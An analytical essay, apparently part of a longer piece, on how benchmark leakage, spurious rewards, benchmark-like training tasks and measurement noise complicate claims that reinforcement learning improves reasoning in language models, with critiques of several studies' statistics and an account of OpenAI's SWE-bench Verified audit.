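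Much of the apparent gain from random rewards comes from a starting score that was too low. The 49.4% came from running the model with its official instructions. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% with the official chat template and 72.2% without it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. After training on random rewards, the model scored 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above the lowest of these baselines but 1.4 and 4.6 points below the two highest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for this problem with baselines, and argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting without any training. Training on correct rewards did, raising the score to 78.5%.

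The random-reward gain comes mostly from eliciting ability the model already had. Leakage may explain part of the 72% that the model could already score, but no experiment on rewards can measure how much.

Later work has not settled why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code, so the Python habit cannot fully explain the effect. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a mathematical account of how spurious rewards can help without contamination. They believe their training questions were new to Qwen because none of the datasets appear among the sources its developers list, though Qwen could still have seen copies from the web.

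On the other side, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified particular layers inside Qwen as the source of the switch to memorised answers. It assumed that a question had leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. That assumption is risky because Du and colleagues' 29 questions also fitted this description, and their starting model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

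All of these experiments used small models that anyone can download, and the main ones used a family released in 2024. They show that a model can improve a lot on an old benchmark without any useful training signal. We can't infer from them how often this happens in commercial models, whose developers train for far longer and use graders that mostly reward the right answer.

### A newer exam or a harder exam?

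The obvious way to avoid leaked questions is to test models on new ones. AIME has new questions every year, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) used the 2024 and 2025 editions to check published claims about RL.

They first measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. They ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The AIME 2024 set has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score on that set by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

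Several published gains disappeared when the models were tested under uniform conditions. The Open-RS models were reported to score 10 to 15 points higher than their starting model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. RL did produce significant gains in Qwen models that had only been pretrained, but some of these gains did not appear on AIME 2025. The researchers concluded that current RL methods were "very susceptible to overfitting".

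Trained models did score lower on the 2025 exam. The untrained ones did too, however, and the team itself describes that exam as more challenging. A harder exam lowers everyone's score, so the gains are more informative than the scores. Subtracting each starting model's result from the trained model's gives the following:

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
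|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| FastCuRL | Small DeepSeek-R1 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Small DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |

DeepScaleR fell from 37.0% on AIME 2024 to 30.3% on AIME 2025, but its starting model fell by almost the same amount, from 28.7% to 22.3%, so the drop is not evidence that RL made DeepScaleR overfit. LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their whole gain over their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the 2025 exam. That model could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones, so RL may have brought out material memorised during pretraining.

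The new questions could also have been too hard for a real improvement to show. Open Reasoner Zero is evidence against that, because it went from 0% to 15.7% on the same exam with a model of the same size. But ten points on AIME is three questions, and a difference of that size between two exams is weak evidence about any one model. Overfitting seems likely for some of these models and unlikely for others, which is a more modest conclusion than Hochlehnert and colleagues drew.

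Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up better on the newer exam. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 18.2 points higher than the standard instruction-following Qwen on the older exam and 18.7 points higher on the newer one.

A model that finished training before either exam took place cannot have memorised either one, so any gap between its two scores must come from difficulty or chance. Evaluators could subtract that gap from other models' gaps to separate memorisation from difficulty more cleanly.

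### Evidence that new questions change little

Scores can fall across all models on a new test for reasons other than overfitting to the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. On the new ImageNet test, newer models lost less than older ones and the ranking held. On the new CIFAR-10 test, scores fell by 3 to 15%, and the order of the models again barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed both drops to slightly harder images.

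This is strong evidence that a test can stay useful after years of reuse, but weaker evidence about leakage, because those classifiers learned from a fixed set of labelled photographs and could not have seen the test on the web.

GSM1k (2024) is a set of newly written maths word problems that imitates GSM8K. Some models scored much lower on these than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time scored only slightly lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek-V3, a predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, on graduate-level science questions from GPQA. It compared the model's scores on the published questions with its scores on paraphrased and withheld ones and found little sign of contamination. The withheld questions are the better test, since a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question after a paraphrase.

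A strong model may well have seen GSM8K, but it can solve such problems without recalling the answers. Leakage inflates a score most when a model has memorised answers to problems it couldn't otherwise solve. That would explain why the leading models did well on the checks, and it also means their good result on easy questions is weak evidence about questions at the edge of their ability. Both checks covered models from 2024, and neither compared a model before and after RL.

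### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. The original fixes and the projects' release notes are public, and many model developers train on them.

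OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, leaked tasks and flawed tests, but only the first involves memorisation.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task and its original repair, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many of the 500 tasks each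 model has memorised.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting named "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, as the release notes record.

The other finding concerns 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct fixes because they required details such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description never mentioned.

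By themselves, these faults make scores too low, and they are not evidence of memorisation. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a good programmer with no inside knowledge might struggle to score above about 84%. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because they were hard to pass, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362.

The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that nobody could infer, a model that remembers the original fix passes, while an equally skilled model that doesn't remember it fails. Near the top of the scale, an extra point is therefore more likely to come from exposure to the tasks than from skill. OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. That is plausible for the rise from 75% to 81%, but the much larger earlier gains did not necessarily come from memorisation,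 and OpenAI itself says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

The audit did not compare models before and after RL, so it does not show whether RL made the leaked repairs easier to recall. OpenAI found rarer and less severe leaks in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement, but that benchmark has since needed an audit too.

### Detecting leaks that happen during RL

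Most leak detectors check a model's probabilities for signs that it was trained on a text. Pretraining trains a model to predict each next word of a text, so the model tends to assign that text unusually high probability afterwards. RL instead rewards whole attempts at a question, so a model can be trained on the same question hundreds of times without the question's text becoming much more predictable.

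*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), presented as the first systematic study of the problem, found existing detectors poorly suited to it. The paper proposes an alternative called Self-Critique, which relies on RL's tendency to narrow a model to one way of answering the questions it has trained on. The method measures the model's uncertainty at each word to test how strongly it keeps to that way of answering.

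The researchers tested Self-Critique on RL-MIA, a benchmark they built for leaks during RL. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random question the model trained on above a random one it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Self-Critique improved the average AUC by up to 30% over earlier detectors. The improvement was up to 55% where questions had leaked in both pretraining and RL, the hardest case for working out what RL contributed.

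*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of contamination inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The paper reports that in contaminated models these numbers reacted more strongly to small disturbances, bunched into fewer directions and became more rigid locally, and that the deviations grew from layer to layer. A detector that combines these signs outperformed detectors that examine only a model's output.

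Outsiders can use LaRA only on models whose weights are public. The developer of a closed commercial model can run it, but could instead search its own list of RL tasks. LaRA would be most useful to an auditor who has access to the model but doesn't trust the developer's list.

Detecting leaked questions gives only an upper limit on how much they raised a score. Suppose a detector correctly finds that 40 of a benchmark's 500 questions were among the RL tasks. Recall of those questions can account for at most 8 percentage points of a gain, or at most 2 if the model already solved 30 of them before RL.

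## Why unseen questions of the same kind are not enough

A developer can remove every leaked question from its training data and still train a model on thousands of tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. The test questions will be new to the model, but it will have trained extensively on similar ones. A held-out split cannot separate the effect of that training from a gain in broader ability.

### How training tasks come to resemble benchmarks

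AI developers build some RL environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from both sides of this market for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

Some of these products closely resemble public benchmarks. One common type gives the model a code repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, as SWE-bench Verified does. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Companies that sell training environments also take orders for benchmarks, although an employee of one said demand for training was 10 to 20 times higher. One researcher thought the best builders of training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

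Other training environments look less like benchmarks. Companies sell working copies of Airbnb, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal, and some coding environments now include the issue trackers and editors that engineers use at work. Even these may resemble future benchmarks, since environment builders and benchmark builders both look for valuable work that a program can grade. Barber and Denain do not estimate what share of training tasks resemble a benchmark, and many of the people they interviewed sell environments.

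Pricing also gives developers a reason to buy the same training tasks as their rivals. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. If developers do buy the same tasks, competing models' scores could rise together on several benchmarks partly because the models had practised on those tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described how RL training tasks can come to resemble benchmarks without any intent to cheat. In a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever replied that pretraining uses all the data there is, whereas people have to choose the tasks for RL. He thought they inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the model to score well when they release it. He compared models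 to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a second student who does nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation, and his account of other companies was partly hearsay. The explanation also assumes, as he said, that models generalise poorly. If they generalised well, practice on benchmark-like tasks would also improve their other work, and the source of the tasks would matter much less.

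Contamination checks do not address this problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 command-line training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for matching text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Three of the groups were versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Such a check can find a copied or reworded Terminal-Bench item, but all 1,535 tasks could pass it and still be good practice for Terminal-Bench.

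### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this kind of practice and measured how much it distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 models that had only been pretrained, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining text.

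Newer models often use more computing power, so the team fitted an equation that allows for this:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same computing power.

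Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

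To test this explanation, the team created a lead artificially by giving the extra practice to some copies of the older models and not to others. The copies with extra practice scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both sets of copies then received further practice, the gaps closed.

Leaked questions could also explain the newer models' lead, so the team changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense). In their usual format, the evaluator checks which of four possible answers the model assigns the highest probability of following the question, without showing the model a list. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the team listed the four answers and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag.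 Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when the team removed the list of options.

Memorization cannot easily explain this result, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without clearly knowing more than older models trained with the same computing power. They would have had the same misleading lead on new MMLU questions in the usual format.

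The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up by learning a real skill that the newer ones already had. The result would then show where the newer models' advantage came from without showing that it was illusory.

Accuracy still rose with computing power after all the models had been given practice, so the finding does not mean that models had stopped improving. It means that the gain since November 2023 in accuracy at a given amount of computing power shrank by about a factor of six. The experiments also covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Results were similar for 36 instruction and chat models, but that test did not isolate the effect of RL.

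Practice also reduced the amount of pretraining models needed before they could beat chance on MMLU. Without practice, they needed about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to pretrain a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount for a model with 410 million parameters. A model that scores at chance on an unfamiliar test may therefore need only modest training to do much better, which matters if the test measures a dangerous capability.

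Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common among athletes.

### Gains that stop at the edge of a benchmark

Training on reworded test questions can raise scores on questions the model has not seen in any form. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that reword a test item without changing its content. The training text of the open model family Olmo contained such duplicates for 76% of the test set of CodeForces, a collection of competition programming problems, and for 100% of the test set of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises.

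In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on duplicates of some of a benchmark's items raised accuracy on its other items by up to 22 percentage points. At realistic rates of contamination, the rise was 10 to 11 points, though it varied between benchmarks. Most of the gain did not carry over to conceptually similar benchmarks. Fine-tuning on non-duplicate items on similar topics produced no such gain, so practice in the subject cannot explain it. The model may have learned something about how that benchmark's authors write and grade their questions.

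This is clearer evidence than the multiple-choice result that gains on held-out questions may not be general, because the comparison tests were close to the original ones and still showed little gain. But the experiments used fine-tuning, and RL could behave differently.

Private tests have a related weakness. Each ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. Models receive the grids as whole numbers rather than pictures. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. These colours match ARC's scheme, but the test instructions had not mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

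ARC Prize is concerned that its private puzzles are so similar to the public ones that a model with enough practice on the public puzzles can overfit to both, even though knowing that 3 means green does not reveal the answer to a private puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this "knowledge-dependent overfitting". ARC Prize believes it is happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but cannot tell whether developers intend it and does not know how much it raises scores. It also believes some of the progress is real, because models can now adapt to tasks further from what they know.

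One remark about colours is weak evidence of a general problem, but it does show that a format can become familiar to models even when the answers stay secret. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive games. Its designers also left out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### Practising on the test itself

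If practice on similar questions is nearly as useful as practice on the test, a model that trains on the test questions should have little advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tried this with two Qwen2.5 models that already followed instructions, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained one copy of each on a benchmark's training split and another copy on its test split, using group relative policy optimisation. Both copies then took the test. The team defined the difference as the Oracle Performance Gap:

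gap = (score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split

On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 87.98% after training on the test questions and 87.04% after training on the training questions, a gap of 1.07% relative to the first score. This was the largest gap in the main experiment, which also covered competition mathematics (DeepScaler) and questions from Spanish medical exams (HeadQA).

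| Benchmark | Model size | Starting score | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
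| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Dividing the gap by the whole score makes it look smaller than dividing it by the improvement. On GSM8K, the 3B model gained 4.96 points when trained on the test questions and 4.02 when trained on the training questions, so about a fifth of the larger gain depended on having seen the test. On most of the other rows, that share was under 5%.

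Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger gaps. On MATH, the 3B model scored 40.00% after fine-tuning on the test split and 31.02% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training split, a relative gap of 22%. The 7B model scored 64.20% and 42.00%, a relative gap of 35%. Chen and colleagues concluded that a train-test split still reveals overfitting in supervised fine-tuning but no longer does in RL.

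This contrast is poor evidence about how a successful fine-tuning run would behave, because the fine-tuning made the models worse. The two models scored 62.20% and 68.80% on MATH before fine-tuning, and even the copies trained on the test questions scored lower afterward. The same happened in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On HeadQA, both models' scores after fine-tuning on the test split match their starting scores to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

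### What a near-zero gap can mean

Chen and colleagues treat a near-zero gap between a model's scores on practised and unseen questions as a fault in the benchmark. They argue that its training and test questions must be too alike to distinguish generalisation from pattern matching. Statisticians would ordinarily take a small gap as evidence that the model has not overfitted to the practised questions.

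A third explanation is that this kind of RL memorises very little. The grader only marks each attempt right or wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the whole answer. Chen and colleagues gave a model at most 25 attempts at each question, five in each of five passes. After training on the MATH test questions, the 3B model still got more than a third of them wrong, so the "oracle" score is not an upper limit on what memorisation could achieve.

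The team also kept the version of each model with the best validation score, which can hide overfitting later in a run. *RLoop* (2025) found that training reward and validation performance diverge as RL continues. The model forgot how to solve some problems while learning to solve others, and eventually it forgot about as fast as it learned. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that higher training rewards did not bring clearly higher test scores, and it warns that a good test score does not rule out overfitting to the training data.

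*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) provides direct evidence that RL can cause memorisation in other conditions. It found that models memorised false statements from their own attempts, especially on the hardest questions, and retained the early ones as training went on. Adding a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as many RL programs do, lowered the paper's memorisation score by only 0.52 points on average.

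Chen and colleagues varied the same penalty in an appendix. The weakest penalty gave the largest gaps, 0.82% on GSM8K and 1.58% on MATH, while the strongest gave 0.25% and 0.28%. One would expect this if a weaker penalty led to more memorisation, although differences of about a point are close to the noise.

The near-zero gap could also arise because both kinds of practice bring out the same existing ability. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that most of the problems models learned to solve during RL were ones the starting model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. If RL mainly makes models more reliable on problems they can already sometimes solve, the choice of practice questions may not matter much.

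The HeadQA results fit this explanation well. The 7B model rose from 52.24% to 75.20%, but it is unlikely to have gained that much medical knowledge from a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Before RL, it had scored lower than the 3B model, which suggests that something other than knowledge was holding it back. Training on a tenth of the questions produced about 90% of the full gain, raising the score to 72.94%. The model had probably learned how to handle the exam, which it could have learned equally well from either split.

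Leakage could have shrunk the gap on MATH too. Wu and colleagues' completion test suggests that Qwen2.5 models had already seen some MATH questions in pretraining, so seeing them again would give the second copy little advantage. Chen and colleagues dismiss this possibility because both copies scored higher after RL than before it, but the experiments with random rewards showed that RL can greatly raise scores on leaked questions.

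However, leakage from Qwen's pretraining does not fully explain the small gap. The appendices report similar gaps, all about 1% or less, for a Llama model, another RL algorithm and three other tests (logic, medicine and multi-step question answering). The small gap is therefore common, but its cause remains unclear. The appendices also omit starting scores, so readers cannot tell how much the models had learned.

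Researchers could decide between the explanations by continuing to train the model on the test split until the model has clearly memorised it. A large gap at that point would mean that the benchmark can detect memorisation and that the original gap was small because the model had memorised little during RL. For now, the small gap does not show that a benchmark is bad. Stronger evidence that unseen questions are not enough comes from changing the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and from testing on neighbouring benchmarks.

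### Harder questions

An average can also hide where a model has improved. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH questions into five levels of difficulty, and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The five 7B copies averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all levels. But each copy beat the average of the others on the level it was trained on, by 2.6 points at level 1 and 9.1 at level 5.

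Each copy's score on its own level came from questions it had trained on, so part of its advantage there could come from memorization. A second experiment tested the 7B copies on unseen questions, and the level 5 copy did much worse on them.

| 7B model | Level 5 questions used in training (%) | Unseen level 5 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| After RL on level 1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
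| After RL on level 5 | 64.0 | 52.5 |

The level 5 copy gained 12 points on questions it had practised but only 2.5 on new ones. This gap is weak evidence of memorisation, and so weak evidence against the idea that RL memorises little. Scores in the unseen test move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions per level, so the gain on new questions amounts to one question. The 3B model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on practised level 5 questions and 25 on new ones. The two experiments also used different versions of the models, because the team chose the versions for the second experiment by their scores on the unseen test.

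The team also reports that training on hard questions carries over to easy ones but not the reverse. In the scores it cites, however, neither kind of training improved the other level. The 7B copy trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, compared with 95.5% for the starting model. The copy trained on level 1 scored 52.0% on level 5, the same as the starting model. The gap between 94.5% and 52.0% mainly reflects how much harder the level 5 questions are.

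The averages on unseen questions are some evidence that training on harder material helps more. The 3B model's average rose from 69.0% to 72.0% after training on level 1 and to 78.5% after training on level 5. For the 7B model, training on any of the three easier levels left the average at 79.0%, while levels 4 and 5 raised it to 81.0% and 81.5%. With 200 questions in total, the standard error of each average is about 3 points, so the result for the 7B model could easily be chance.

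### Questions further from the training set

Chen and colleagues next measured how gains change as questions become less like the training data, which a regulator would need to know to infer one gain from another. They pooled 44,785 problems and used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, sorted the rest into five bands by distance from those 2,000, and drew 80 test problems from each band.

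| Distance from the training problems | Gain of 3B model (points) | Gain of 7B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| Second | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | 1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The team concludes that narrow training can harm performance on distant questions. But with 80 problems per band, each problem is worth 1.25 points, so the 7B model's loss of 2.5 points amounts to about two problems and the 3B model's loss to three. If a model can solve about half of all such problems, the standard error of its score on 80 of them is

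√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The starting and trained models answer the same problems, so the uncertainty in a gain is usually smaller than if the two scores came from separate samples. If the trained 7B model failed six problems that the starting model had solved, and solved four that it had failed, the standard error of the change would be about √10 / 80, or 4 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 5, so the data would be compatible with no harm.

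The steady decline in gains from near to far problems is better evidence than the reversal at the end. Five gains in random order would fall at every step only once in 120 times, and both models show this pattern. However, the two results are not independent, because both models answered the same problems. The team also reports gains without the starting scores for each band, so the distant problems may have left less room for improvement. Distance was measured with a single model of meaning, and the team acknowledges that another could have sorted the problems differently.

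### Rules that contradict what a model knows

For the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems so that each included a false rule that the tested model had to use. One problem defined average speed as time divided by distance and required the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The right answer under that rule is 1/60, but the model answered 60. Another problem required finding the number of divisors of 12 by adding (2 + 1) and (1 + 1), which makes 5. The model multiplied them as usual and answered 6.

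After RL on MATH, the 3B model scored 64.2% on ordinary problems and 36.0% on the rewritten ones, and the 7B model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The models still applied the false rule correctly in more than a third of the rewritten problems, which recitation alone would not allow, although Chen and colleagues call the drop "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. Some of the failures may have come from faulty questions. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable.

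The team reports no scores for the starting models on the rewritten problems, in the main results or the appendices, so we can't tell whether RL caused the fall. If the 7B model also scored 41% on them before training, RL did not harm its ability to follow an unfamiliar rule. If it scored 30%, RL raised its score by 11 points, and if it scored 55%, RL made it worse at this skill.

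## How far gains carry over to other kinds of task

Even the most distant questions in Chen and colleagues' experiment were mathematics problems. A company that trains a model on mathematics may also want to know whether the model has become better at reading contracts, and a regulator may care about tasks even less like mathematics. Researchers study this by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its improvement on that task with its improvement on others.

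### Eighteen models and their starting points

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 18 open-weight models. They searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for RL-trained models with published training data and 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, then added larger versions of the same models, up to 32 billion. They tested each trained model and its starting model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in coding and five that they call knowledge-intensive, which cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

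RL raised scores by an average of 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere. For each model, the team calculated the change in a domain as

Δ = Σ N × R × (score after RL − score before RL) / Σ (N × R)

where N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R is the number of times the model attempted each one, and the sums run over the domain's benchmarks. A large benchmark therefore counts for more than a small one.

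The two averages depend heavily on a few models. The table shows two fairly typical models, then all five whose scores changed by more than 20 points on either measure.

| Model | Trained on | Change in trained domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Maths | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | Code | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| Skywork-o1-Open 8B | Code and maths | +7.0 | −26.4 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
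| Absolute Zero Coder 14B | Code | +25.0 | +24.3 |
| Thespis 8B | Chat | −26.0 | −4.7 |
| Fino1 8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |

Without those five, the average change is +1.5 points in the trained domain and 0.0 elsewhere. The remaining 13 models still gained more where they had trained, but they no longer lost anything outside. (The paper also disagrees with itself about the 7B Absolute Zero model, giving its loss outside coding as 23.3 points in one table and 38.8 in another.)

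Some of the extreme changes look like problems with answer format. TabFact asks whether a table supports a claim, so guessing should score about 50%. Skywork's score on it fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, probably because the model stopped giving answers the grader could read. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the 7B Absolute Zero model rose from 0.5% before RL to 76.8% after. Its starting model was built for coding, so RL is unlikely to have taught it basic Python.

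Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain, so they had no gains to carry over. Of the ten that improved, four also improved in other domains and six got worse there. These counts summarize the evidence on transfer more fairly than the two averages do, and they are much less one-sided.

A cap on answer length may explain some of the losses. The team cut off every answer at 16,192 tokens (word fragments), or sooner if the model's own limit was lower. RL often teaches models to reason at greater length. When Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a model on coding problems at Amazon, 11 to 28% of its attempts hit a limit of 64,000 tokens. A tight cap can therefore lower a model's score even if the model has become better at the task. This might have happened to DeepCoder 14B, which scored 4.3 points lower than its starting model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test,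 and 4.6 points lower on AIME 2024.

The comparison also treats the whole difference in score between two published models as an effect of RL. One of Nvidia's Llama models, listed as trained on instruction following, went from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. Instruction-following training alone is unlikely to have produced that gain, so other training probably contributed.

### Training on one domain at a time

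To isolate the effect of RL, Hu and colleagues used it to train three copies of a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) that had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, one on coding problems and one on knowledge questions from many subjects, with 40,000 examples each and the same algorithm and settings. The table shows the change in points on some of the benchmarks.

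| Test | Trained on maths | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP (code) | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
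| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that mathematics and code help each other, while neither helps with law, finance or medicine. The controlled experiment supports the first claim in only one direction. Training on mathematics improved scores on most of the coding tests, but training on code lowered GSM8K scores and barely changed MATH-500 scores. The evidence that code helps mathematics comes mainly from the 18 published models, where those trained only on code improved by an average of 15.4 points on mathematics. Much of that gain comes from the 7B Absolute Zero model, which could hardly answer a basic Python exercise before RL and rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K.

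The evidence supports the second claim better. LegalBench scores hardly changed under any of the three kinds of training, and MedQA and FinBench scores fell under all of them. However, the copy trained on knowledge questions lost the most on FinBench, so the distance between mathematics and finance cannot fully explain the losses. That copy had learned its practice task well, with its average training reward rising by 71%, but it still got worse at knowledge-intensive tests overall. Something common to all three runs may have hurt performance on FinBench, or the tasks labelled "knowledge" may be too varied to count as one domain.

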